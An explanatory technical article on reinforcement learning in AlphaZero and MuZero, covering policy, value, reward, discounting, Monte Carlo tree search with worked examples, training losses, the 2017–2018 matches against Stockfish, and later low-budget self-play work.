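# Policy, value and reward in AlphaZero, MuZero and their successors

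## What do "policy", "value", "reward" and "model" mean?

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion. Its successor, MuZero, searches ahead without a programmed copy of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a record across 57 Atari video games.

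AlphaZero and MuZero choose moves in broadly the same way. A neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, takes in a position and outputs a few predictions. A search procedure then uses these predictions to look ahead. AlphaZero's network predicts a policy and a value, and MuZero's also predicts a reward. These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, without being given the correct answers. "Value" and "reward" have different meanings in this field, although they sound like near-synonyms in everyday English.

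### State, action and reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world in two. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The environment responds with a new state $S_{t+1}$ and a single number, the reward $R_{t+1}$. Two functions describe how the environment behaves:

$$p(s' \mid s, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(s, a, s')$$

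The first is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the second is the reward for that transition. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

A single observation may not meet that condition. In chess, the current board is not quite enough because some draws depend on earlier positions, so Schrittwieser's team gave MuZero the last 100 board positions to let it predict draws correctly. One frame of an Atari game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Programs therefore usually combine several recent frames, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017).

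The environment computes the reward. The agent's actions affect which rewards it receives, but not how they are computed. A person has usually decided what counts as reward. For example, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), which describes the standard software for Atari research, defines the reward separately for each game, typically as the change in score from one frame to the next. If the score goes from 400 to 450, the reward is 50, whatever the agent's network had predicted.

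### Return and discount

An agent that cared only about the next reward would play most games terribly. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones usually weighted less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$ once more. (Some authors write $r_t$ for the reward that follows the action at step $t$, where others write $R_{t+1}$. The quantity is the same.)

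Suppose an agent has two actions open to it. The first earns 3 points now and nothing later. The second earns 0, then 0, then 10. With a discount of 0.9, the first has a return of 3 and the second has

$$0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1,$$

so the second wins easily. With a discount of 0.5 the same 10 points shrink to $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$, and the agent does better to take the 3. The two actions tie when $\gamma^2 \times 10 = 3$, at a discount of about 0.55. Nothing in the game differs between these cases, only the weight that the designer put on delay.

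The return can also be computed backwards, one step at a time, because $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Most learning methods in this field rely on this identity. On the slower path, the return is 10 just before the last reward, 9 one step earlier, and 8.1 at the start.

One reason to discount rewards is that a task that never ends and pays 1 point per step has an infinite undiscounted return, whereas with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is exactly 10. Another is that Atari agents generally perform better when they train on discounted rewards, as Machado and colleagues note, even though researchers then judge them on the undiscounted score. Discounting discourages an agent from putting off points that it could have now, but it also means that the agent trains on a different quantity from the one its designers measure.

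MuZero used a discount of 1 in board games, so a reward counted the same however late it came. In Atari it used 0.997, so a reward 230 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counted about a twentieth as much.

### Policy

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that an agent takes action $a$ when it is in state $s$. In each state, the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1. An agent that always takes the 3 points has a policy, and so does one that flips a coin, even if neither estimates which choice is better.

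If AlphaZero's network gives a knight move a probability of 0.7, it would play that move seven times in ten when choosing from its policy alone, without search. The 0.7 is not the chance of winning after the move. Even in a hopeless position, the policy may put a very high probability on one move if it is the only legal move that avoids immediate checkmate.

### Value

Value is a prediction of return, and it comes in two forms. The state value is the expected return from a state, given that the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there:

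$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The action value is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy only afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all random outcomes, both in the environment and in the agent's choices. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each action: $V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$.

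In the two-action example with a discount of 0.9, the action values are 3 and 8.1. If the agent chooses between them by flipping a coin, the state is worth $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 8.1 = 5.55$. If it takes the slower path nine times in ten, the state is worth 7.59, and if it always does, 8.1. The rewards are the same in all three cases, but the value changes because it depends on how the agent will behave. Similarly, a position can be worth much more to a strong player than to a weak one. The optimal value is the highest that any policy can reach, here 8.1. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that every Markov decision process has a policy without randomness that attains it.

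The slower action is the better choice even though its immediate reward is 0, which shows that value and reward can differ greatly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that an effective agent chooses actions by their value rather than their immediate reward, which is why so many algorithms are devoted mainly to estimating values accurately.

The formulas above define the true value under a policy, which a network can only approximate. A reward already received can't be inaccurate in that way, though it may be a poor measure of what the designer wanted. In MuZero, "reward" can also refer to one of the network's outputs, which predicts the reward the environment will later supply.

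*Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes two ways an agent can learn value estimates when it is unclear which of its many actions deserves credit for a result. The agent can wait until the end and then credit or blame everything it did. Or it can use bootstrapping, which adjusts its estimate for a state after a single step, using the reward it just received plus its own estimate for the next state. Suppose the agent is one step short of the state where the 10 points are available, and it currently puts that state's value at only 6. Bootstrapping gives a target of $0 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, when the right answer is 9. The agent learns something before it receives the 10 points, but the error in its estimate for the next state carries over into the target until that estimate improves.

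### Models, and learning without one

A model is whatever the agent uses to predict what follows from an action. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the classical kind into a part that predicts the next state and a part that predicts the reward received during that transition. An agent with a model can plan by working through the consequences of actions it hasn't taken.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore distinguish model-free methods, which learn how to act without learning a model, from model-based methods, which learn a model and then use it to work out how to act. A well-known model-free example is the Deep Q-Network, an earlier Atari program. It estimates $Q$ directly from experience and picks the action with the highest estimate, without predicting the next screen.

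Suppose the final reward in the two-action example drops from 10 points to 2. A model-based agent that learns of the change can correct one entry in its model, recompute the value of the slower path as $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$, and immediately switch to the action worth 3 points. A model-free agent still has 8.1 stored for the slower action, and will keep preferring it until it has received the smaller reward often enough to bring that estimate below 3.

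When MuZero appeared, planning with a model had a mixed record. Programs that planned with exact rules dominated chess and Go, but model-free methods were well ahead on Atari, where a program had to learn its model from the screen. Small errors in a learned model can compound as the agent looks further ahead, and planning with bad predictions may produce worse results than not planning.

AlphaZero is hard to place in the two-way split because it plans with a model but didn't learn that model. Its programmers supplied the rules of the game, whereas MuZero learns its own model. Researchers sometimes leave out a model they could have supplied. The Atari emulator, for example, can save and restore a game, so a program could use it to try a move, see what happens and rewind, but MuZero didn't use it this way.

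### Self-play and tree search

Self-play means the agent generates its own training games by playing both sides. AlphaZero's latest network chooses the moves for both players, then learns from the finished games, without using any human games. The opponent therefore improves whenever the agent does. Atari games have only one player, so MuZero just plays them.

Both programs choose moves by combining the network with a search. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts around 80 turns, so the number of possible continuations has more than 120 digits. For Go, it has about 360. No program can check them all, so the policy steers the search towards a few plausible moves, and the value lets the search stop early by judging a position without playing out the rest of the game.

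Monte Carlo tree search combines them. It grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time. Each simulation has four steps.

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, the search follows moves already in the tree. It favours moves that the network's policy rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often. (AlphaZero has an exact formula for this trade-off.)
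2. **Expand.** On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, the search adds it.
3. **Evaluate.** The network assesses the new position, giving a value for it and a probability for each move from there. Older programs often played a quick, rough game to the end at this point and used the result.
4. **Back up.** The search carries the new value back along the path and updates the average for every move on it. In a two-player game, what is good for one side is bad for the other, so the value counts in opposite directions on alternate moves.

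Schrittwieser and colleagues count three stages, because they treat evaluation as part of expansion. MuZero ran 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari.

When the search ends, the number of times it tried each move gives a new policy, called the search policy. If 600 of 800 simulations began with the same move, that move gets a probability of 0.75. The policy prior is the network's own policy before any search. The search policy is usually better because it draws on hundreds of evaluations, while the prior draws on one.

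### One verdict, or a running score

The same definitions cover two different kinds of game. In chess and Go, the rules give an outcome only at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat this outcome as a reward on the final step, with every earlier reward equal to zero. Since the discount is 1, the return from any position in the game is the final result. The value of a position is therefore the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If a player will win 50% of the time, draw 30% and lose 20%, the position is worth 0.3.

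In Atari games, the agent earns points throughout play, and its score is their sum. The number of points awarded at a time varies enormously from one game to another. An episode often ends when the player loses the last life, but the software may also cut it off after a fixed number of frames. Neither ending counts as a win or a loss. To judge whether a final score of 6,000 is good, researchers have to compare it with an outside reference, such as the scores of human testers.

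So an Atari agent usually receives no negative reward when it loses its last life. It loses the points it would have gone on to collect, and only a good value estimate reflects that loss in advance. Machado and colleagues point out that agents often struggle to learn what losing a life means when training episodes run until the game is over. Some researchers therefore ended each training episode at the first lost life, though others found that this could make agents play worse. Machado's team recommended ending episodes only when the game itself ends, partly because counting lives gives the agent game-specific knowledge that it was supposed to do without.

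## How does AlphaZero learn from nothing but the final result?

At the end of a chess game, AlphaZero receives a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. This number doesn't show which moves won or lost the game, and the winner may have played several bad ones. AlphaZero therefore also trains on its own searches. The network uses the searches to learn which moves deserve attention, and the result to learn how good the positions were.

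### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. It had two networks. The policy network learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by self-play. The value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played against itself. To judge a new position during a search, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, a game played quickly to the end with partly random moves.

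AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It used no human games or playouts, and it replaced the earlier two networks with one that had two outputs. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It had trained for three days, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

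AlphaZero is AlphaGo Zero without the parts that suit only Go. The rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from every position. AlphaZero doesn't do this, because chess pawns move only forwards. It also estimates the expected outcome rather than the probability of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with its best network so far, and a newer network had to win 55% of test games to replace it. AlphaZero drops this test and always uses the latest network. It used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the exploration noise, but trained a separate network for each.

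### One network, two outputs

The network is a function of the position $s$:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

$\theta$ (theta) stands for the network's weights, which are all its adjustable numbers. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$. The value $v$ is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is.

For chess, the input is 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Most of them mark where each kind of piece stood in the last eight positions, and the rest cover information such as castling rights and repeated positions. The policy output covers 4,672 moves, 73 for each of the 64 squares a piece might leave. Nearly all of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues,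 2021) describes 20 blocks of layers that feed both the policy and value outputs, so a feature that helps predict the winner is also available for choosing a move.

### Choosing which move to examine

Each simulation picks its way down the search tree from the root, which is the current position. The rule for picking is known as PUCT. The P stands for the predictor, which is the network's policy, and UCT for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", an older search rule. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, give the formula. The search takes the move with the highest score:

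$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}} \times \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \times P(s,a)$$

where

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$, from the viewpoint of the player choosing it, and 0 if no simulation has tried the move;
- $P(s,a)$ is the policy prior for the move;
- $N(s,a)$ is how often this search has tried the move, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from $s$;
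- $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant, set by the designers, which controls how much the search explores.

The term after the plus sign is a bonus for exploring. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus, while visits to the alternatives slowly raise it.

A very low prior can still keep the search from trying a move. With a constant of 1.25, a move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.035 after 800 simulations of other moves, so a brilliant sacrifice might never be visited. During training, AlphaZero therefore adds noise to the priors at the root: $P(s,a) = (1-\epsilon)\,p_a + \epsilon\, d_a$, where the $d_a$ are random numbers that add up to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the total probability comes from the noise, and an unpromising move occasionally receives enough of it to be explored properly.

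### Expansion and backup

When a simulation takes a move with no visits, the program uses the rules to work out the resulting position and runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies the priors for the moves available there, and each of those moves starts with $N = 0$ and $Q = 0$.

The program then carries the network's value for the position back to the root, reversing its sign at each step. The network evaluates a position for the player to move, so after a move by White, a value of 0.2 for Black counts as −0.2 for White. Every move on the path gets one more visit and a new average:

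$$N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a) + 1, \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{v_s - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)}$$

where $v_s$ is the new value from the viewpoint of the player to move in $s$.

Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search instead of averaging evaluations. It assumes that each side will pick its best reply and passes the value of that one line up the tree, so a single badly wrong evaluation can reach the root. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree. They didn't test this explanation separately, but AlphaZero did play well with far fewer evaluations, about 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

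### A search worked by hand

Suppose a position has only two moves. The network gives one a prior of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and the constant is 1.25.

On the first simulation $N(s)$ is zero, so both bonuses vanish and the formula leaves a tie. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a low-cost chess program on AlphaZero's plan that avoids the tie by using $\sqrt{\max(1, N(s))}$, which lets the prior decide. The favourite goes first. The network values the new position at 0.2 for the opponent, so the favourite's average becomes −0.2. Its score for the second simulation is

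$$-0.2 + 1.25 \times 0.7 \times \frac{\sqrt{1}}{1+1} \approx 0.238,$$

and the other move's score is

$$0 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times \frac{\sqrt{1}}{1+0} = 0.375.$$

The search tries the other move. If that visit returns +0.4, the scores become about 0.419 and 0.665, and the search stays with it.

It doesn't stay forever. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every later visit to a move returns the same value as the first. (In a real search, each visit normally evaluates a new position further down, so the averages change.) The first ten simulations then go as follows.

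| Simulation | Favourite's score | Other move's score | Move tried | Visits so far (favourite, other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 | favourite | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.375 | other | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.419 | 0.665 | other | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0.558 | 0.617 | other | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.588 | favourite | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.452 | 0.610 | other | 2, 4 |
| 7 | 0.514 | 0.584 | other | 2, 5 |
| 8 | 0.572 | 0.565 | favourite | 3, 5 |
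| 9 | 0.419 | 0.577 | other | 3, 6 |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.561 | other | 3, 7 |

At simulation 5 the search tries the favourite again, although its only visit went badly, because three visits to its rival have raised the favourite's bonus. By the end the favourite has 3 visits and its rival has 7, so their shares of the visits are 0.3 and 0.7, the reverse of the network's 0.7 and 0.3.

The result depends on some seemingly minor choices, such as using 0 as the value of an untried move. In a bad position 0 is optimistic, so the search will spread over many moves. Braun's program gives untried moves a starting value slightly below the estimate for the position they come from. If the other move had started at −0.4, its score for the second simulation would have been −0.025, and the search would have repeated the favourite.

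### From visit counts to training

The search policy comes from the visit counts at the root:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n_a^{1/\tau}}{n_1^{1/\tau} + n_2^{1/\tau} + \cdots + n_m^{1/\tau}}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of visits to move $a$ and $m$ is the number of legal moves.

The temperature $\tau$ (tau) controls how sharply the policy favours the most-visited move. Visits of 3 and 7 give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 when $\tau = 1$, and about 0.16 and 0.84 when $\tau = 0.5$. In the training runs that McGrath and colleagues describe, AlphaZero drew its moves at random from the visit counts for the first 30 plies (a ply is one player's turn) and then always played the most-visited move. The early randomness keeps self-play from repeating the same game.

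Visit counts are more reliable than the averages $Q$. A move can have the highest average after a single lucky evaluation, but it collects hundreds of visits only if its evaluations stay high as the search goes deeper.

When the game is over, each position in it becomes a training example with two targets, the numbers that the network should learn to reproduce. One is the search policy $\pi$ for that position. The other is the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

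$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ is the squared error of the value. If the network predicts 0.1 and the player wins, the error is 0.81, and if the player loses, it is 1.21. Over many games, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average result. For the earlier example position, with its 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses, training therefore moves $v$ towards 0.3, although each game's result is 1, 0 or −1.

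The middle term, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} = -\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, is the cross-entropy between the search policy and the network's policy. It is smallest when the two policies are equal. In the two-move example it starts at $-(0.3 \ln 0.7 + 0.7 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.95$ and would fall to about 0.61 if the network learned to output 0.3 and 0.7.

The last term is a regulariser, the sum of the squares of all the weights multiplied by a small constant $c$. It discourages the large weights that a network can use to memorise its training examples.

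The final result doesn't appear in the policy term. If a player searches well and still loses, the network learns to copy the player's search exactly as it would have after a win.

### Why the loop improves play

Policy iteration is an old reinforcement learning method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes the value of each state under the current policy. Policy improvement then changes the policy so that it picks actions with higher values. In a small problem where both steps are exact, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last, and the process ends at an optimal one.

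AlphaZero runs an approximate version. The search performs the improvement, because it moves visits towards moves with higher values. The network copies the search policy, so the next search begins where the last one left off: in the example, with most of the prior already on the better move. Meanwhile the improved policy plays out complete games, and their results correct the value output. (Later researchers have tested whether the search needs the policy output at all.)

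Search improves on the policy of a trained network. Braun measured the same network with and without search on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system, where a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. Without search, the network played its most probable move and rated 1,658. It rated 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, and 3,251 with 100,000.

The argument is less obvious for an untrained network, whose values are noise. Trudeau and Bowling state that the search improves the policy only as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. Otherwise the search may concentrate its visits on a bad move, which the network will then copy. Improvement probably begins near the end of the game. A search that starts two moves from checkmate can reach it, and the rules score it exactly, whatever the network outputs. The network learns to recognise such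 positions, which gives searches that start slightly earlier reliable values to use. In the terms of the last section, the policy learns by bootstrapping from value estimates, while the value learns from the actual result.

McGrath and colleagues studied what the value output learns by trying to predict it from human chess concepts at different stages of training. Early on, material (which side has more and stronger pieces) was the main predictor, and subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility became important only much later. Nobody told AlphaZero that a queen is worth more than a pawn, whereas Stockfish's programmers supplied piece values as part of its evaluation. AlphaZero learned this from results alone, because players with an extra queen win more often. The study's method detects correlations, so it can't prove that the network calculates with these concepts as a human player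 would.

### Why AlphaZero predicts no reward

An agent that plans ahead usually has to know what reward each action will bring. AlphaZero doesn't need to predict rewards because its programmers gave it the rules of the game, which determine every reward. The reward is zero until the game ends. When a simulation reaches checkmate or a draw, the program gets the result from the rules and backs it up in place of the network's value. If the simulation stops earlier, the program backs up the network's value, which estimates the final result. A third network output for reward, alongside policy and value, would only duplicate what the rules already provide.

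A win in Go counts as +1 whatever the margin, which allows careless play once a win looks safe.

Some training labels don't come from the rules of the game. The 2017 version of AlphaZero counted chess and shogi games as draws if they ran too long. In 80% of games in McGrath's training runs, AlphaZero resigned once its value estimate implied an expected score of 5% or less. It played the other 20% to the end. Resigning saves a lot of computation, but the label then depends on the network's own value estimate. If the position was defensible, the whole game is labelled with the wrong result.

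Braun describes an earlier version of the program that searched the late stages of long games only shallowly and left most of those positions out of training. The network therefore learned little about how to finish off a won game, and more games ran into the length limit. Every position from an unfinished game was labelled using one of the shallow searches, so the network's own errors partly replaced the real results it needed to correct its values. At the worst point, 27–32% of games hit the limit and 36–38% of new training positions carried such a label. Play recovered after Braun restored the endgame positions and ran a full search wherever a game was cut off, but other changes were made at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each one helped.

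### One label for a whole game

Even when every value label is correct, the labels come from few results. A game of 80 plies produces 80 policy targets, one from each search, but only one result, which serves as the value target for all 80 positions. Trudeau and Bowling argue that this scarcity slows the training of the value output, which in turn slows improvement in the search's ability to find better policies.

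AlphaZero's chess training drew 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in all, from 44 million games, so each result served as a target about 65 times on average. Neighbouring positions are very alike, and a network that sees too many from one game may memorise how that game ended. McGrath's team limited the number to an average of 30 per game.

Each label is also noisy. The earlier position worth 0.3 gets labels of +1, 0 and −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.78. Averaging the results of 100 independent games would still leave a typical error of about 0.08, which is more than the difference in value between many good and mediocre chess moves. A hundred positions from the same game don't reduce the error in the same way, because they share one result. And since AlphaZero makes some random moves in training, a player may lose from a winning position because of a random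 move later in the game.

Trudeau and Bowling's remedy, Go-Exploit, starts many self-play games from an archive of earlier positions. Games that begin partway through are shorter, so more of them can be completed with the same amount of computation. In Go on a small 9×9 board, the average number of games completed per training step rose from about 75 to at least 147. The average squared error of the value predictions in ordinary games fell from 0.293 to between 0.214 and 0.241, depending on the version of Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit won 75–80% of its games against standard AlphaZero after 300 training steps and 64–67% after 900. In Connect Four its win rate was lower, at 59–64% by the end of training.

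These experiments support the diagnosis but don't quite isolate it. Starting from the archive also exposes the network to a wider variety of late positions and reduces the need for random moves, so the extra results are only one of three possible causes. Both games are also far smaller than chess or full-size Go.

### The matches of 2017 and 2018

Scarce labels mattered less to DeepMind because it could generate a great many games, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for self-play alone. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of chess training. The version that played the match against Stockfish had trained for nine hours, and it won 28 games and drew 72. AlphaZero also beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40.

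Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected to the chess result. He said that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, that it had too little memory for its many search threads, and that the version used was a year old.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, called the 2017 results preliminary and announced a full evaluation. In the new chess match, both sides had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, according to Pete in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. Scientific American reported win rates of 91% against Elmo and 61% against AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor. By the usual Elo formula, the chess results imply a lead of about 100 points in the first match and about 52 in the second. The conditions Romstad objected to may well account for some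 of the difference, but AlphaZero still won convincingly without them. Stockfish has since improved a great deal, and DeepMind never made AlphaZero public.

### Self-play on a small budget

Braun's preprint of September 2026 reports running AlphaZero's method, which once seemed to require a company's worth of hardware, on one rented machine with eight consumer graphics cards. In two and a half days it played 3.25 million games, about a fourteenth of AlphaZero's 44 million. The rental cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led up to the final run. The strongest rating, 3,251, came from matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on its search, and isn't comparable with AlphaZero's published ratings.

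The basic loop is the same as in 2017, but several changes get more training signal from each game. The network predicts separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so it can distinguish a certain draw from a position that either side might win, even though both have a value of 0. Up to a tenth of each value target comes from the search's estimate for the position, so positions from the same game no longer share the same label. About half the games start from archived positions, an idea that Braun takes from Trudeau and Bowling. For every position in a finished game, the network also learns to predict the search policy at the next move and the number of moves left. Braun didn't measure the separate effect of most of these changes.

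KataGo, an efficient open-source relative of AlphaZero, plays most of its training moves after a quick search and searches only a random minority in full. This finishes games sooner and so yields more results, but it produces fewer good policy targets. Braun tried a similar scheme in chess and dropped it. Chess games are shorter than full-size Go games and their value targets were already easy enough to learn, so the extra results didn't seem to make up for the lost policy targets. How much the scarcity of results matters therefore seems to depend on the game.

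Braun also tried to save computation by predicting which positions needed a deep search and searching the others much less. For the same total computation, the search policies came closer to those of a very deep search, but the networks trained on them ended up 60–100 Elo points weaker. Braun tentatively suggests that in easy positions a shallow search mostly returns the network's own prior, so the target can be accurate but leave the network with almost nothing new to learn.

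## Why did MuZero add a reward prediction?

When AlphaZero's search reaches a checkmate, the program gets the result from the rules. MuZero's search doesn't have the rules, and in an Atari game it has to compare moves that earn different numbers of points during play. DeepMind therefore gave MuZero's network a third output, which predicts the reward for each action in the search.

The reward prediction was new only compared with AlphaZero, since classical models already predicted rewards. Schrittwieser and colleagues name value prediction networks, a 2017 method, as perhaps MuZero's closest precursor. Those networks looked ahead using predicted rewards and values but had no policy output. One could equally describe MuZero as a reward-predicting model with AlphaZero's policy and search added.

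### Three functions

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\ldots,o_t) \qquad\quad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad\quad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

- The representation function $h$ turns the recent observations $o$ into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers that stands for the current position.
- The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action. It outputs the predicted reward for that action and the next hidden state.
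- The prediction function $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

Superscripts count imagined actions, starting from the current position. The dynamics function predicts the reward because the reward depends on both the position and the action, while the policy and value depend only on the position. On the same Atari screen, for example, firing may earn 50 points and waiting none.

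In Atari, the representation function receives the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, because an action doesn't always have a visible effect. It compresses them into a 6×6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell. The search then uses only these grids. Each simulation runs the dynamics and prediction functions at most once and stores the results in the tree, so a simulation takes about as much computation as it does in AlphaZero.

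AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search doesn't use the rules, except to exclude illegal moves at the root, where the real game can supply the list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree it excludes no moves, but the network quickly learns to give hardly any probability to those that never occur in its training games.

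MuZero's hidden state only has to support correct predictions, so it doesn't need to resemble a board or a screen. A model is called value equivalent if, starting from the same real position, a path through it yields the same total reward as the same actions would in the real environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that controls a wireless network. Its model can ignore the texture of the terrain, but it has to predict how actions affect delays, battery use and interference. In a game that awards points during play, a model that can't account for those points can't be value equivalent.

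### What the loss measures

To train the network, MuZero picks a position from a stored game and runs the representation function on it. It then runs the dynamics function five times, using the actions that the agent really took next. After each step it compares the predictions with what happened. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} E_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) + \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[ E_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + E_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

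Each $E$ measures one kind of error, $t$ is the step of the stored position, $u$ is the reward the environment gave, and $r$ is the predicted reward. The reward errors start at $k=1$ because the dynamics function hasn't run before then. As in AlphaZero, the policy term compares the network's policy with the search policy, and the last term is the regulariser. The value term compares the predicted value with a target $z$, which MuZero calculates differently in board games and in Atari.

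MuZero trains its representation, dynamics and prediction functions together. If the network predicts the fifth reward wrongly, the error propagates back through all five applications of the dynamics function to the representation function, and training adjusts both. The reward term therefore also helps determine what information the hidden state carries.

### Why MuZero needs rewards

Atari games award points throughout play, but an accurate value estimate for a position covers only the points still to come. To compare two possible sequences of actions, MuZero's search must also count the rewards it predicts along each one before the position being valued.

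Atari games are also too long for AlphaZero's way of labelling positions. They can last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame, which makes up to 27,000 decisions. It doesn't wait for the end of the game but sends the latest stretch of play to training every 200 moves. The value target for Atari combines $n$ observed rewards with a bootstrapped value:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

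The last symbol, $\nu_{t+n}$ (nu), is the search's estimate of the value of the position the agent reached $n$ steps later. MuZero used $n = 10$. With a discount of 0.997, most of the target usually comes from this bootstrapped estimate. If a game gives 1 point per step forever, the true value is about 333. The ten observed rewards contribute 9.9 to the target, and the estimate contributes 323. An error in the estimate passes into the target almost in full, and correcting it takes many rounds of training.

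The rewards in this formula are real, read from the record of the game. The length of Atari games explains why MuZero trains on rewards, but it doesn't by itself explain why the network predicts them. The network has to predict rewards because the search takes place inside a learned model. The search tries out actions that the agent hasn't taken, so their rewards aren't in any record. Without rules or an emulator, the network has to estimate them. Predicted rewards also affect the value targets indirectly, because the search uses them to calculate $\nu$.

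### Two paths through a search

After each simulation, MuZero carries the result back along the path, as AlphaZero does, but it adds up the predicted rewards on the way. If the path ends at depth $l$, the estimated return from depth $k$ is

$$G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma\, r^{k+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{\,l-k-1}\, r^{l} + \gamma^{\,l-k}\, v^l$$

This is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards from that point on, plus the discounted value of the leaf, the new position at the end of the path. The search includes it in the average $Q$ for the action chosen at depth $k$.

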